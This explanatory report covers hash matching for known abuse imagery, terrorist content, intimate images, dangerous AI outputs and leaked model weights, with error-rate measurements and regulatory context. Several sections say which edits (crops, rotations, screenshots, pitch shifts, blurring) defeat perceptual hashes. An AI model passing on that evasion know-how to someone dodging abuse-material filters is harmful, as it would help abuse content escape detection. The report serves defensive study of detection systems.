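# Limits of hash matching for detecting known dangerous AI outputs and leaked model weights

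## What is hash matching, and what would it look for in AI?

Hash matching finds further copies of files that someone has already examined and judged harmful. A program computes a short code from a file, called a hash, and looks for the same or a very similar code on a list of hashes of known harmful items. Online services began using the technique against images of child sexual abuse after 2009, and shared lists now also exist for terrorist content and for intimate pictures shared without the subject's consent. Much of the appeal is that the list contains only hashes, so a company can check its users' uploads against material that it could not lawfully keep.

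AI developers and regulators deal with similar files. A model may produce text or an image that a reviewer judges dangerous, and someone may then repost it elsewhere. A thief or careless insider may leak a model's weights, after which anyone can copy the file, alter it and upload it under another name. Whether a list of hashes would catch the next copy depends on the kind of hash and on how much a file can change and still count as a copy.

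### Exact codes and tolerant codes

A hash function turns a file into a short code, and the same file always produces the same code. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides hash functions into cryptographic and perceptual ones.

A cryptographic hash, or digest, looks random, and changing one pixel of a picture or one character of a text produces a digest that bears no resemblance to the old one. Different digests prove that two files differ, and equal digests practically prove that they are identical, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share a digest under a secure function such as SHA-256. Researchers already use digests for bookkeeping on AI models. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, recorded the SHA-256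 digest of every model file and media file in their benchmark. When they rebuilt the media collection two days later on fresh machines, they used the digests to confirm that every image, recording and clip was identical to the original.

This exactness is a problem for matching pictures in circulation. When Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA, its tool for finding abuse images, it explained that resizing a photograph or saving it in another format changes its hash, even though the photograph looks the same to a viewer.

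Perceptual hash functions are designed to give similar codes to files that look or sound alike to a person, even if the files aren't identical, so that the distance between two codes reflects the difference a person would notice. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls this soft hashing, as opposed to hard hashing, which matches only exact copies. Like Ofcom, it sorts soft hashes into three designs. The first divides a picture into squares and describes each by its brightness or edges, and the second breaks the picture down into waves. People choose the features in advance for both of these designs. The third, the neural hash, uses a trained neural network to compute the code from features it learned in training.

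Hash matching for similar images compares whole pictures, regardless of what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Microsoft says PhotoDNA finds copies of an image and cannot identify a person or an object in it.

### One perceptual hash, step by step

The best-known hand-designed function is pHash. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used a version of it to remove duplicates from a very large collection of pictures for training image generators. Their version is simple enough to work through by hand.

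The program first turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes colour and fine detail and leaves 1,024 brightness values. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, a standard mathematical method that rewrites those values as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves describe the broad layout of the picture (bright sky above, dark ground below), and fast waves describe edges and texture. The program keeps only the 64 slowest waves, an 8-by-8 block. It finds the median of their strengths, then writes a 1 for every wave above the median and a 0 for every other. The resulting code is 64 bits, or eight bytes, for a photograph that may have taken up several million bytes.

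Compression and resizing change the code little because they mostly disturb fine detail, which the code never contained. Mirroring the picture moves its light and dark areas, so the code changes a great deal even though a person recognises the photograph at once.

To compare two codes, the program counts the positions at which they differ (the Hamming distance). Here are three invented codes, cut to 16 bits for legibility:

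```
A   1011 0010 1110 0100
B   1011 0110 1100 0100
C   0011 1100 0110 1001
```

A and B differ in two places. A and C differ in eight, or half, which is the average for two random codes. Someone has to set a match threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. A new file with code *h* matches the list if the list contains some code *h′* with *d*(*h*, *h′*) ≤ *t*, where *d* is the distance and *t* the threshold. With *t* = 3, B matches A but C does not. With *t* = 0, only identical codes match, so B is missed.

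Aubin and colleagues found that, among real pictures, groups of images at a distance of 2 out of 64 were copies that nobody could tell apart by eye. At a distance of 4, the function still matched re-encoded versions with slightly different resolution or colour. But they also found groups at a distance of only 1 that shared only their layout, such as a shoe, a memory card and a drawing of a pill, each centred on a white background.

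A looser threshold raises the detection rate, which is the share of altered copies of listed items that the system matches to the right entry. But it also raises the false match rate, which is the probability that two unrelated items match. No threshold eliminates both missed copies and false matches, and how often each occurs in practice has to be measured.

### The functions that matter here

PhotoDNA is the oldest of the well-known systems. Microsoft Research created it and developed it further with Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College. In December 2009, Microsoft donated it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. PhotoDNA is one of the systems that cut pictures into squares. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion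 Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) gives the length of its code as 1,152 bits.

Facebook, now Meta, began work on PDQ as early as 2015. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, announced its public release and acknowledged that it owed much to pHash, though the company's engineers built PDQ from the ground up. PDQ gives each picture a 256-bit code and a quality score. The score flags nearly featureless pictures, which are the most likely to match something unrelated. PDQ can also be used to match videos. A program hashes the frames one by one and counts how many have a close counterpart. In the version that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, two frames counted as close if their codes differed in at most 31 of the 256 bits.

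NeuralHash is Apple's neural hash. A network reduces the picture to a list of numbers, and a further step turns that list into a code of only 96 bits. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) illustrates the intended behaviour with a colour photograph and its black-and-white version, which have the same NeuralHash. Apple planned to use it to check photographs on users' devices before they reached its iCloud storage service.

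Learned copy-detection descriptors also come from neural networks, but they keep the list of numbers instead of reducing it to a short code. SSCD, trained on pictures from the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, produces 512 numbers per picture. At 32 bits per number, that takes 16,384 bits, or 64 times the size of a PDQ code. The program compares two lists by the angle between them and applies the threshold to that angle. The longer lists need more storage but tolerate more changes to a picture. Aubin and colleagues ran SSCD after pHash and removed another 5.22 million near-duplicates, including crops and colour changes that pHash had missed.

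### From judgement to action

A match shows only that a new file resembles a listed one. A person must already have judged the listed file harmful.

In the arrangement Microsoft described in 2009, NCMEC works with law enforcement to identify abuse images and computes a PhotoDNA hash for each. It sends the hashes to online services, which compare them with pictures on their own systems and remove copies. Davis and Rosen describe the same sequence for terrorist propaganda. Facebook identifies an item, removes it, hashes it, and shares the hash through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, so that other companies can remove the item too.

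A second person should review matches before anyone acts on them. Under Apple's plan, staff would have been unable to see anything until an account had passed a set number of matches. They would then have looked at the matching pictures, and Apple would have disabled the account and reported it to NCMEC only after they confirmed the matches. The owner could have appealed. Young and colleagues also recommend manual review of soft-hash matches, because unrelated items sometimes match and people attack these systems.

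A reviewer checking a match needs something to compare the new file with, so somebody has to store at least a small version of the original, and for some material that may be illegal. Ofcom notes that if nobody has kept the originals, it may be impossible to check whether a match is genuine. An operator who starts with a weak hash function may also be stuck with it, since a better function would need the original files to produce new hashes.

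### Four ways to go wrong

A match can fail or mislead accidentally or because someone deliberately caused it to, and the literature has several names for each case. The rest of this report uses the following terms.

- **Evasion**: someone alters a listed item so that it no longer matches, while it still serves its purpose. A person who re-posts an abuse image after adjusting it for this reason is attempting evasion.
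- **Natural collision**: two unrelated items match although nobody altered either for the purpose. The shoe and the memory card are an example, and Ofcom reproduces a pair of quite different, unedited photographs that share one NeuralHash.
- **Forged match**: someone deliberately alters a harmless item so that it matches a listed one. The aim might be to get an innocent person reported, or to bury the reviewers in false alarms.
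- **Inversion**: someone recovers information about an item from its hash alone. The result need not be a perfect picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues test for inversion by asking whether a thumbnail rebuilt from the code is good enough to pick out the original among other pictures.

With secure cryptographic hashes, accidental collisions and forged matches are not a practical worry, but evasion takes no skill because any change to the file prevents a match.

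### What a model looks like as a file

Hash matching works on files, and a trained AI model is stored as one or more files. What the model has learned is in its weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Anyone who has the checkpoint and suitable software and hardware can run the model without permission or monitoring from the company that trained it.

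People who have a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training the model further, usually on far less data than the original training used, which shifts many of the weights slightly. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, such as four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes weights that contribute little or sets them to zero. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Each of these produces a derivative model. People do all four routinely and for innocent reasons, so a leaked checkpoint is likely to lead to altered versions even if nobody is trying to hide where they came from.

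### Three targets, and three meanings of "the same"

Suppose, then, that someone sets out to build a hash list for AI.

A hash list for AI could include known dangerous outputs, meaning pictures, recordings or text that a model produced and a person judged harmful. For re-posted pictures, "the same" means what it means for abuse imagery, that a viewer would take the two for one picture, and perceptual hashing is the natural tool. Text is harder to match because two sets of instructions for making a poison can be equally dangerous and share hardly a sentence. Matching them would require comparing their meaning, which none of the picture hashes above measures.

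An exact copy of a leaked checkpoint is identical to the original down to the last bit, and comparing the files' SHA-256 digests can confirm this with near certainty. But the test misses a copy with even one bit changed, and somebody has to obtain the suspect file to hash it.

For someone tracing a leak, a derivative model counts as "the same" model if its weights began as the leaked ones. A fine-tuned copy has different weights from its parent and may also behave differently, which is often the purpose of fine-tuning. Digests cannot show this descent, so researchers have turned to weight fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of a model meant to survive such changes.

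For any of the three targets, a hash list can contain only what someone has already found. *CaseLinker* (2026), which describes a system for analysing reports of internet crimes against children, calls hash-based tools highly effective at identifying known material at scale but notes that they cannot detect anything new. This limit does not affect the three targets equally. The hash of a dangerous output can go on a list only after the output has appeared and somebody has recognised it as dangerous. A developer, however, could record the digests of its own checkpoints as soon as it saves them, long before any leak.

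## What have shared hash lists achieved where they are already used?

Shared hash lists have been used longest against child sexual abuse material. American companies that become aware of such material must report it to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Members of the public sent about 170,000, and online services sent the rest.

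NCMEC builds its hash list from this stream. Analysts review an image or video at least three times to confirm that it shows abuse before its hash goes on the list for companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had volunteered to take them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to get it removed, keeps a separate list. IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers* reports that this list covers over 2.8 million confirmed images. Some images are probably on both lists, so adding the totals would overstate the coverage.

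NCMEC also uses hash matching in its own work. Once an analyst has labelled a file, software recognises later copies, so staff don't have to look at them again. Companies sent 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. About 34.5 million files, or 62% of the total, were therefore duplicates. NCMEC sorts files using both software and staff analysis, so hash matching doesn't account for every duplicate. Still, analysts labelled 14.6 million files that year and could hardly have labelled all 55.7 million that companies sent. They spend the time saved on newer images, where a child may still be in danger.

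### What the counts leave out

None of these numbers is a detection rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many copies of listed files passed through a service, including those its software missed, and missed copies leave no record.

The counts also depend on which companies scan. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. A service that reports very little may have few offenders among its users, or it may not be scanning.

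In December 2020, a legal change barred online platforms in the European Union from voluntarily scanning for abuse material, until a temporary exemption allowed it again. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports for EU countries fell by about 58% during the gap. The fall probably happened because companies had stopped scanning, since the amount of abuse material in circulation is unlikely to have dropped that far at once. This is decent evidence that voluntary scanning produces most of the reports, although hash matching is only one of the methods involved. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026.

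The large share of repeats needs careful interpretation, because a service that relies on a hash list will report mostly known material, whatever proportion of the abuse material on its systems is new.

### Terrorist propaganda and intimate pictures

Companies exchange hashes of terrorist propaganda through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, following the sequence that Davis and Rosen described. The matching works as it does for abuse images, but a match is less conclusive. A recruiter and a news programme may both post the same execution video, and their copies will have the same hash, so someone has to look at the surrounding post to tell propaganda from reporting.

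The harm in sharing intimate pictures lies in the lack of consent, which a reviewer cannot see in a picture, so the lists start with submissions from the people depicted. NCMEC runs a service called Take It Down for people who fear that someone may share explicit pictures taken of them before they were 18. It computes a hash of each picture or video and passes the hashes to participating platforms. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering more than 273,000 images and videos. These figures measure requests for help, not how many copies the platforms then found.

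StopNCII does a similar job for adults. Ofcom concluded in its *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, that hash matching is an effective way to detect intimate images shared without consent. It recommended that certain services use a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

### Screening what a model learns from

AI developers can use the same lists to clean the pictures they collect for training, which may include abuse material. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in October 2022, was trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a very large public dataset. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse, reports in *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found abuse material in the model's training data in December 2023. LAION, the organisation that curated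 the dataset, then took the dataset down.

By then the model had been public for 14 months. Withdrawing the dataset did not affect copies people had already downloaded, and Thorn reports that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities devoted to such images. Scanning a dataset can keep abuse material out of a model only if it happens before training.

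Amazon scans data before training, and in 2025 its scans led to a long public misunderstanding. NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked as related to generative AI in the first half of that year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers and the press release for a US Senate bill presented the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for AI-generated pictures, text prompts and old pictures found in training data.

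In January 2026, Amazon explained that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). An automatic tool had compared training data with a database of known abuse material. An Amazon spokesperson said the company used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning, which yields a high percentage of false positives". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false alarms only the week before. It also said that Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, so it had nothing to check.

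Amazon later published the full count in its transparency report for 2025. It had scanned billions of publicly available items, removed 1,098,047 that its tool flagged, and reported every one to NCMEC. Human reviewers then confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60% of those flagged, were false alarms, and Amazon retracted those reports. Amazon (2026) gave the same figures in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley and said it had since added filters that substantially reduce false alarms. Amazon did not name the hash function or the threshold in either document.

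Of the tool's alarms, 99.6% were false, but most items raised no alarm. If "billions" means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged no more than about one item in 1,800, and reviewers confirmed abuse material in no more than about one in 450,000. When the target is that rare, a tool can be right about nearly every harmless picture even though only one in 250 of its alarms is real. Anyone searching a large collection for a few dangerous AI outputs would have the same problem.

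The loose threshold was a reasonable choice for cleaning training data. Amazon lost about a million harmless pictures out of billions, which matters little, and probably caught some altered copies that a stricter setting would have missed. Its mistake was to send the unreviewed matches to NCMEC, which has to treat each report as a possible crime. These matches made up about one in twenty of the reports NCMEC received that year.

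Developers other than Amazon also find abuse material in training data. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports of such material in 2025, excluding Amazon's.

### Screening what users upload

Amazon handled its photo storage service differently. Amazon Photos checks uploads with Safer, Thorn's matching tool, and human reviewers verify each match before Amazon reports it. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. Amazon doesn't say how many matches its reviewers rejected, so nobody can compare the error rates of the two systems, but it has not had to announce a mass retraction of reports from Amazon Photos.

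Some AI services let users upload a picture and ask for an altered version or a new picture based on it. The IWF offers its list to AI companies for blocking known abuse images at upload and for cleaning training data. NCMEC's 2025 reports included more than 30,000 about users who tried to generate abuse material by uploading images and adding text prompts. More than 145,000 others concerned people using AI tools to alter abuse files without a prompt. The breakdown doesn't show how the companies detected these cases, so hash matching may account for many of them or few. A list can block a known picture at upload, but companies use classifiers to look for newly generated abuse images.

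Adoption among AI companies has been patchy. Thorn (2025) collected progress reports from companies that had signed a set of child-safety principles, but did not verify them. In January 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, had not yet added matching against verified lists of abuse material to its moderation. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, had not yet introduced detection of abuse material in users' inputs. Both companies were already checking users' text prompts.

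### What the law now asks for

American law requires companies to report abuse material once they know of it, but using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. For intimate pictures, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, requires a platform that receives a valid request to remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. If "identical" means bit-for-bit identical, a cryptographic hash is enough to find those copies, and the duty does not cover resized ones.

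Britain has gone further. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend measures for companies to take. A company that follows all the relevant recommendations counts as complying with its legal duty, though it may protect users in another way if it can show that this meets the same duty. *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*, from the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), notes that the first codes already expected high-risk services, including small file hosts, to use hash matching to detect abuse material. SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* reports that two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, introduced perceptual hash matching after Ofcom raised serious concerns about their compliance.

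The intimate-image measure that Ofcom confirmed in May 2026 covers several kinds of high-risk service: pornography sites, file-sharing and storage services, and sites with more than 700,000 monthly British users. It also covers large services at medium risk. At the time, Ofcom expected the measure to come into force that autumn.

On 16 November 2026 the government laid a wider set of changes before Parliament. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, described them in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026). Ofcom now recommends hash matching for known abuse material on pornography services that carry users' uploads, and for terrorist material on other services. It also recommends that relevant services look for previously unidentified abuse images, which a hash list cannot detect. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues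 the codes, so they cannot apply before mid-January 2027.

In its press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says a platform can remove matching content "without anyone having to see it first", which makes the system sound simpler than it is. Removing content without review is reasonable with a strict threshold and a well-checked list, but with a threshold as loose as Amazon's, it would delete about 250 harmless pictures for every illegal one.

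### Why the lists work, and whether AI files are similar

Abuse images are shared repeatedly. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. Because the same files recur for so long, a single hash may match thousands of times, which makes three reviews per hash worthwhile.

A dangerous picture or recording made by AI could circulate in the same way, if people repost it. A dangerous text is less likely to, since anyone who can still get the model to answer can ask again and receive different wording. The hash of the first answer might then match nothing for years. Leaked weights are closer to abuse images in this respect. Training a leading model costs far more than most people can afford, so anyone who wants the model without paying for it needs the leaked file or something made from it. The original file could keep circulating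 for as long as people find the model useful, though altered versions would soon circulate too.

Shared lists of abuse material also benefit from a fairly stable legal definition. There are borderline cases, and NCMEC has a separate category for exploitative images that may not meet the legal standard, but two trained reviewers will usually agree on how to classify an image. They would agree less often about whether an AI output is dangerous. The danger of an explanation of how a toxin works depends on its detail, on what textbooks already contain and on what the reader can do with it, so two companies could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same page.

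A leaked checkpoint requires no such judgement, because the developer knows whether it released the file. But if the developer later publishes the weights, copying them may become legal, and someone has to remove the hash from the list.

Companies can act on NCMEC's and the IWF's entries because they trust the people who checked them. A shared list of dangerous outputs would need equally trusted reviewers. Those who review weapons instructions would have to be specialists, and somebody would have to store the originals securely. A developer can vouch for the digests of its own checkpoints with almost no effort, but a site that hosts models would still need some assurance that the developer was listing only its own files and not a competitor's.

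Comparing hashes takes little computation, which is how Amazon could scan billions of items. The IWF offers a matching tool for small businesses, *Image Intercept*. Computing the digest of a checkpoint means reading a very large file once, which a site that already stores and distributes the file can easily do. Recognising a derivative model takes more work, because it requires computing a weight fingerprint from the weights themselves or from the running model.

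None of this helps if the files never pass through a service that checks them, as the European figures showed. A public site can hash every model that users upload, but it cannot check a checkpoint that someone copies from one private server to another.

The lists held by NCMEC, the IWF and StopNCII contain hashes of pictures and videos, but there is a small precedent for listing models. According to Thorn, Civitai keeps an internal hash database to stop people re-uploading images it has removed, and apparently models too, although the wording is ambiguous. In October 2024 Invoke reported using "Thorn's hashlist to block problematic models", so at least one AI company has checked models against another organisation's list. The purpose was child safety, and blocking models considered harmful is a different task from tracing a leak. Thorn's progress report, the source of the quotation, does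 not give the size of the list, the number of models blocked or the kind of hash, so it is unclear whether the check would catch an altered copy.

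## How often does hash matching err when nobody is trying to fool it?

Amazon's million retracted reports came from one deployment with a deliberately loose threshold, and Amazon has not said how many listed images its tool missed. Researchers who build their own test collections can measure both false matches and misses, because they know which pictures are copies of which. The errors in this section arise in ordinary use, when a website recompresses a picture, a user trims its edge, or two unrelated photographs happen to get similar codes.

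### What a looser threshold costs

Many services rely on PhotoDNA, but few independent tests of it exist. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, measured both kinds of error at a range of thresholds. A PhotoDNA code is a list of 144 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Steinebach calculated the distance between two codes as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so identical codes have a distance of 0. Microsoft has not published the threshold it uses.

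Steinebach took 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses and shrank them to 400 pixels on the longer side. He then altered them and counted how many altered copies stayed within each threshold. He also compared the originals with one another to look for false matches.

| Threshold | Detected after heavy compression | Detected after a 9-pixel crop | Detected after a 19-pixel crop | Originals that falsely matched another |
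|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

Compression and resizing made little difference at any of these settings, but cropping made a large one. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA missed five out of six copies that had lost nine rows and columns of pixels, a change few viewers would notice. A threshold of 225 caught nearly all of them but also produced the first false matches.

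The result also depends on the size of the pictures. Steinebach repeated the nine-pixel crop on 40,000 photographs, most of them 640 pixels long, from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. About 87% stayed within a threshold of 150, because nine pixels are a smaller share of a larger picture. He recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, but warned that a service checking billions of pictures a day might need a stricter one.

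A larger test of false matches compared 600 COCO photographs with a database of 160,000. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph, which is a correct match. The next closest, at a distance of 221, were two shots from the same series. PhotoDNA therefore made no false match at the recommended thresholds in about 96 million comparisons, though whether that is good enough depends on the length of the hash list.

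### Why a long list needs a tiny error rate

Suppose a service compares a harmless picture with a list of *N* items, and each comparison has a probability *p* of producing a false match. Each comparison adds *p* to the expected number of false matches, so the total is:

```
expected false matches per query = N × p
```

This holds even if the comparisons are not independent, because expected values always add. If *p* varies from item to item, its average takes its place. The probability that a harmless picture matches at least one item is at most *N* × *p*, and is close to that when *N* × *p* is small and false matches do not cluster on a few pictures.

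With a list of ten million items, slightly shorter than NCMEC's, a false match rate of one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per comparison would produce an average of one false match for each harmless picture. To keep false matches below 1% of queries, the service needs *p* below 0.01 ÷ 10,000,000, or 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹, a service that checks 100 million harmless pictures a day would still have a million false alarms, and reducing them to a hundred would require a rate of 10⁻¹³.

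Steinebach's 96 million comparisons were too few to confirm a false-match rate of 10⁻⁹. Even if a test of that size finds no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times too high for the ten-million-item list.

For ten million SHA-256 digests, by contrast, *N* × *p* is below 10⁻⁷⁰.

### Detection at a fixed false match rate

Detection rates for different hash functions are comparable only if the functions produce false matches at the same rate. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each function in their October 2026 benchmark. They tested 21 image methods, including PDQ, but left out PhotoDNA and NeuralHash for licensing reasons.

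The researchers' list held 98,985 product photographs from Amazon's marketplace. Of these, 5,000 were the "registered" originals, and the rest were included as possible false matches. The researchers altered 2,000 of the originals in 35 ways each, such as compressing the photograph or pasting it onto another. Together with the unaltered versions, this gave 72,000 queries that should match. They applied the same alterations to 1,514 photographs of products not on the list to get queries that should match nothing.

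They used about half of these harmless photographs to set each threshold, aiming for a false match rate of 10⁻⁷ per comparison, and the rest to check the result. The formula above gives 98,985 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.01, so roughly 1% of harmless queries should match something. In the check, PDQ falsely matched 267 of 26,820 harmless queries, almost exactly 1%.

A copy counted as detected only if its original was the closest item on the list and was within the threshold distance. The table gives the detection rate and the share of copies whose original was the closest item, regardless of distance.

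| Method | Bits per picture | Detected at 10⁻⁷ | Right original closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge | 8,192 | 75.5% | 91.9% |
| SSCD | 16,384 | 71.2% | 92.9% |
| DINOv2 (larger version) | 24,576 | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| PDQ, also trying mirrored and rotated versions | 256 | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| PDQ | 256 | 49.5% | 57.9% |
| pHash | 64 | 37.3% | 56.3% |
| dHash, a simple hash of brightness differences | 64 | 0% | 56.0% |

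The top two methods are learned copy-detection descriptors. Their training data had a non-commercial licence, so the researchers judged that a commercial service could not deploy them as released. The best method such a service could freely use was DINOv2, a general-purpose image network not trained to detect copies.

Finding the right original is not enough, as the dHash row shows. dHash put the right original first about as often as pHash did, but it gave unrelated pictures such similar codes that no usable threshold could meet the target. At the stricter rate of 10⁻⁸, the 64-bit pHash failed too, because even accepting only identical codes would have produced too many false matches. SSCD lost only 1.5 percentage points at that rate, and the smaller version of DINOv2 lost about four.

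The benchmark could not test the false-match rate of 10⁻⁹ per comparison needed for a list of ten million items. The queries used to set its thresholds made about 2.7 billion comparisons, so a threshold at that rate would have been based on only about three false matches. For a list as long as NCMEC's, the detection rates in the table are therefore slightly too high for the best descriptors and far too high for short codes.

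### Which changes defeat the match

The results differed sharply between types of edit, which the averages don't show. Every kind of function matched images almost perfectly after compression, resizing and most changes of brightness or colour. Those edits cover much of what happens to a picture when somebody saves it from one website and posts it on another.

The hand-designed hashes failed when a picture's geometry changed. After a centred crop that kept 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while SSCD did so for 98% of the pictures and the smaller DINOv2 for 91%. PDQ also scored 0% after a 15-degree rotation. Mirroring and quarter turns are easier to handle because a program can compute the codes of all eight orientations and try each, which is why PDQ improved from 49.5% to 54.6%.

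When the researchers placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best learned descriptor found the original 18% of the time, the best commercially usable one 4%, and the hand-designed hashes never. Each of these functions describes the whole image with one code, and the listed picture fills only part of a screenshot. Someone who takes a screenshot of an AI-generated picture along with the chat window around it makes this kind of copy.

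PDQ's 49.5% is an average over 35 alterations that the researchers chose and weighted equally, so it doesn't mean that PDQ misses half the copies in circulation. The detection rate in practice could be far higher if most people re-post files with at most recompression, or close to zero if most share screenshots. Nobody has published how common each alteration is among abuse images or AI outputs. The alterations tested were ordinary, and the same hash functions did worse when the researchers attacked them deliberately.

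Audio and video recordings follow a similar pattern, with different weak points. The researchers set thresholds so that 1% of harmless queries were wrongly matched. Chromaprint, an open audio fingerprint, detected 70.4% of altered recordings and ranked the right track first for every five-second excerpt of a 30-second track. Raising the pitch by two semitones cut that to about 1%. For video, the frame-by-frame version of PDQ detected 57.7% of altered clips but failed whenever the crop kept only half the width and half the height.

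The video thresholds also wrongly matched between 3.2% and 6.8% of harmless clips, instead of the intended 1%. The researchers had set them using only 20 source clips, several from the same films. An operator who tunes a threshold on a small or uniform sample can expect a similar gap between the intended and actual error rates.

### When harmless pictures have twins on the list

Amazon's catalogue contains many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, or one ring with different stones. Kazempourradi and colleagues removed these before taking the measurements above. With the near-copies left in, detection at the 10⁻⁷ setting fell to about 20% for most methods, so the choice of function hardly mattered. PDQ dropped from 49.5% to 21.4%, and the challenge winner from 75.5% to 21.2%.

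The cleaning had removed 486 of the original 2,000 harmless photographs, almost a quarter, because they had near-copies elsewhere in the collection. With those photographs back in, far more than 1% of harmless queries had a near-copy on the list. Holding false matches at 1% therefore required a threshold strict enough to exclude nearly all the near-copies. But a near-copy's code is about as close to the listed picture's code as an altered copy's is, so the strict threshold excluded most altered copies too.

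The ranking also depends on how the researchers removed near-copies from the collection. They counted two pictures as near-copies if any one of PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2 judged them so, which removed many pictures that these functions would have confused. When they required two of the three to agree, SSCD's detection rate fell from 71.2% to 51.2%, while PDQ's fell only from 49.5% to 47.1%. The learned descriptors' advantage over PDQ is therefore less certain than the table suggests, at least where near-copies are common, although these descriptors are still much better at recognising crops.

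The researchers also tried a second check, which accepted a match only if enough small details lined up between the query and the stored original. It detected no more copies for the same number of false matches, because near-copies have the same details in the same places.

How much this matters depends on what is on the list. If a picture from an abusive series matches another picture from that series, the match is technically false, but the reviewer still finds abuse. The two shots at a distance of 221 in Steinebach's test were a harmless example of the same thing. False matches are a bigger problem when the near-copy is innocent. If someone listed a dangerous picture made by altering a popular photograph, every ordinary copy of that photograph could set off an alarm.

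### Why faces collide more often

A false match rate is an average, and the rate may be much higher for some kinds of picture. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and an equally large set of pictures without people. They did not alter any pictures to force a match, and they needed no knowledge of how the functions work.

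Neither function produced a false match among the pictures without people. Among the faces, NeuralHash produced 12 natural collisions, in which two different photographs received exactly the same code. The first appeared after about 2¹⁶ images (roughly 70,000), whereas an ideal 96-bit code would be expected to need about 2⁴⁸.

The gap looks less extreme when counted in comparisons. Each new image can collide with every earlier one, so *n* images make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 2¹⁶ images:

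```
65,536 × 65,535 / 2 = 2,147,450,880, or about 2^31 pairs
```

The same rule explains the 2⁴⁸ figure. Two ideal 96-bit codes match with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so finding a collision takes about 2⁹⁶ pairs, and about 2⁴⁸ images contain that many. NeuralHash needed only about 2³¹ pairs of faces, so on faces it is only about as good as an ideal 31-bit code.

The full set of 202,599 faces makes 20.5 billion pairs, of which twelve collide. This is a false match rate of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, just below the 10⁻⁹ limit for a ten-million-item list if a 1% false alarm rate is acceptable. NeuralHash is thus much weaker than its length suggests, but it may still be usable for unblurred faces under that condition.

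Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the weakness to the individual bits. In a good code, each bit is 1 about half the time and is independent of the others. For faces, 30 of NeuralHash's 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many pairs of bits tended to agree or disagree. For pictures without people, no bit was that lopsided. All portraits have roughly the same layout, which probably explains the difference. Heavily blurring the photographs raised the number of false collisions from 12 to 270, which matters because offenders may blur faces to avoid identification.

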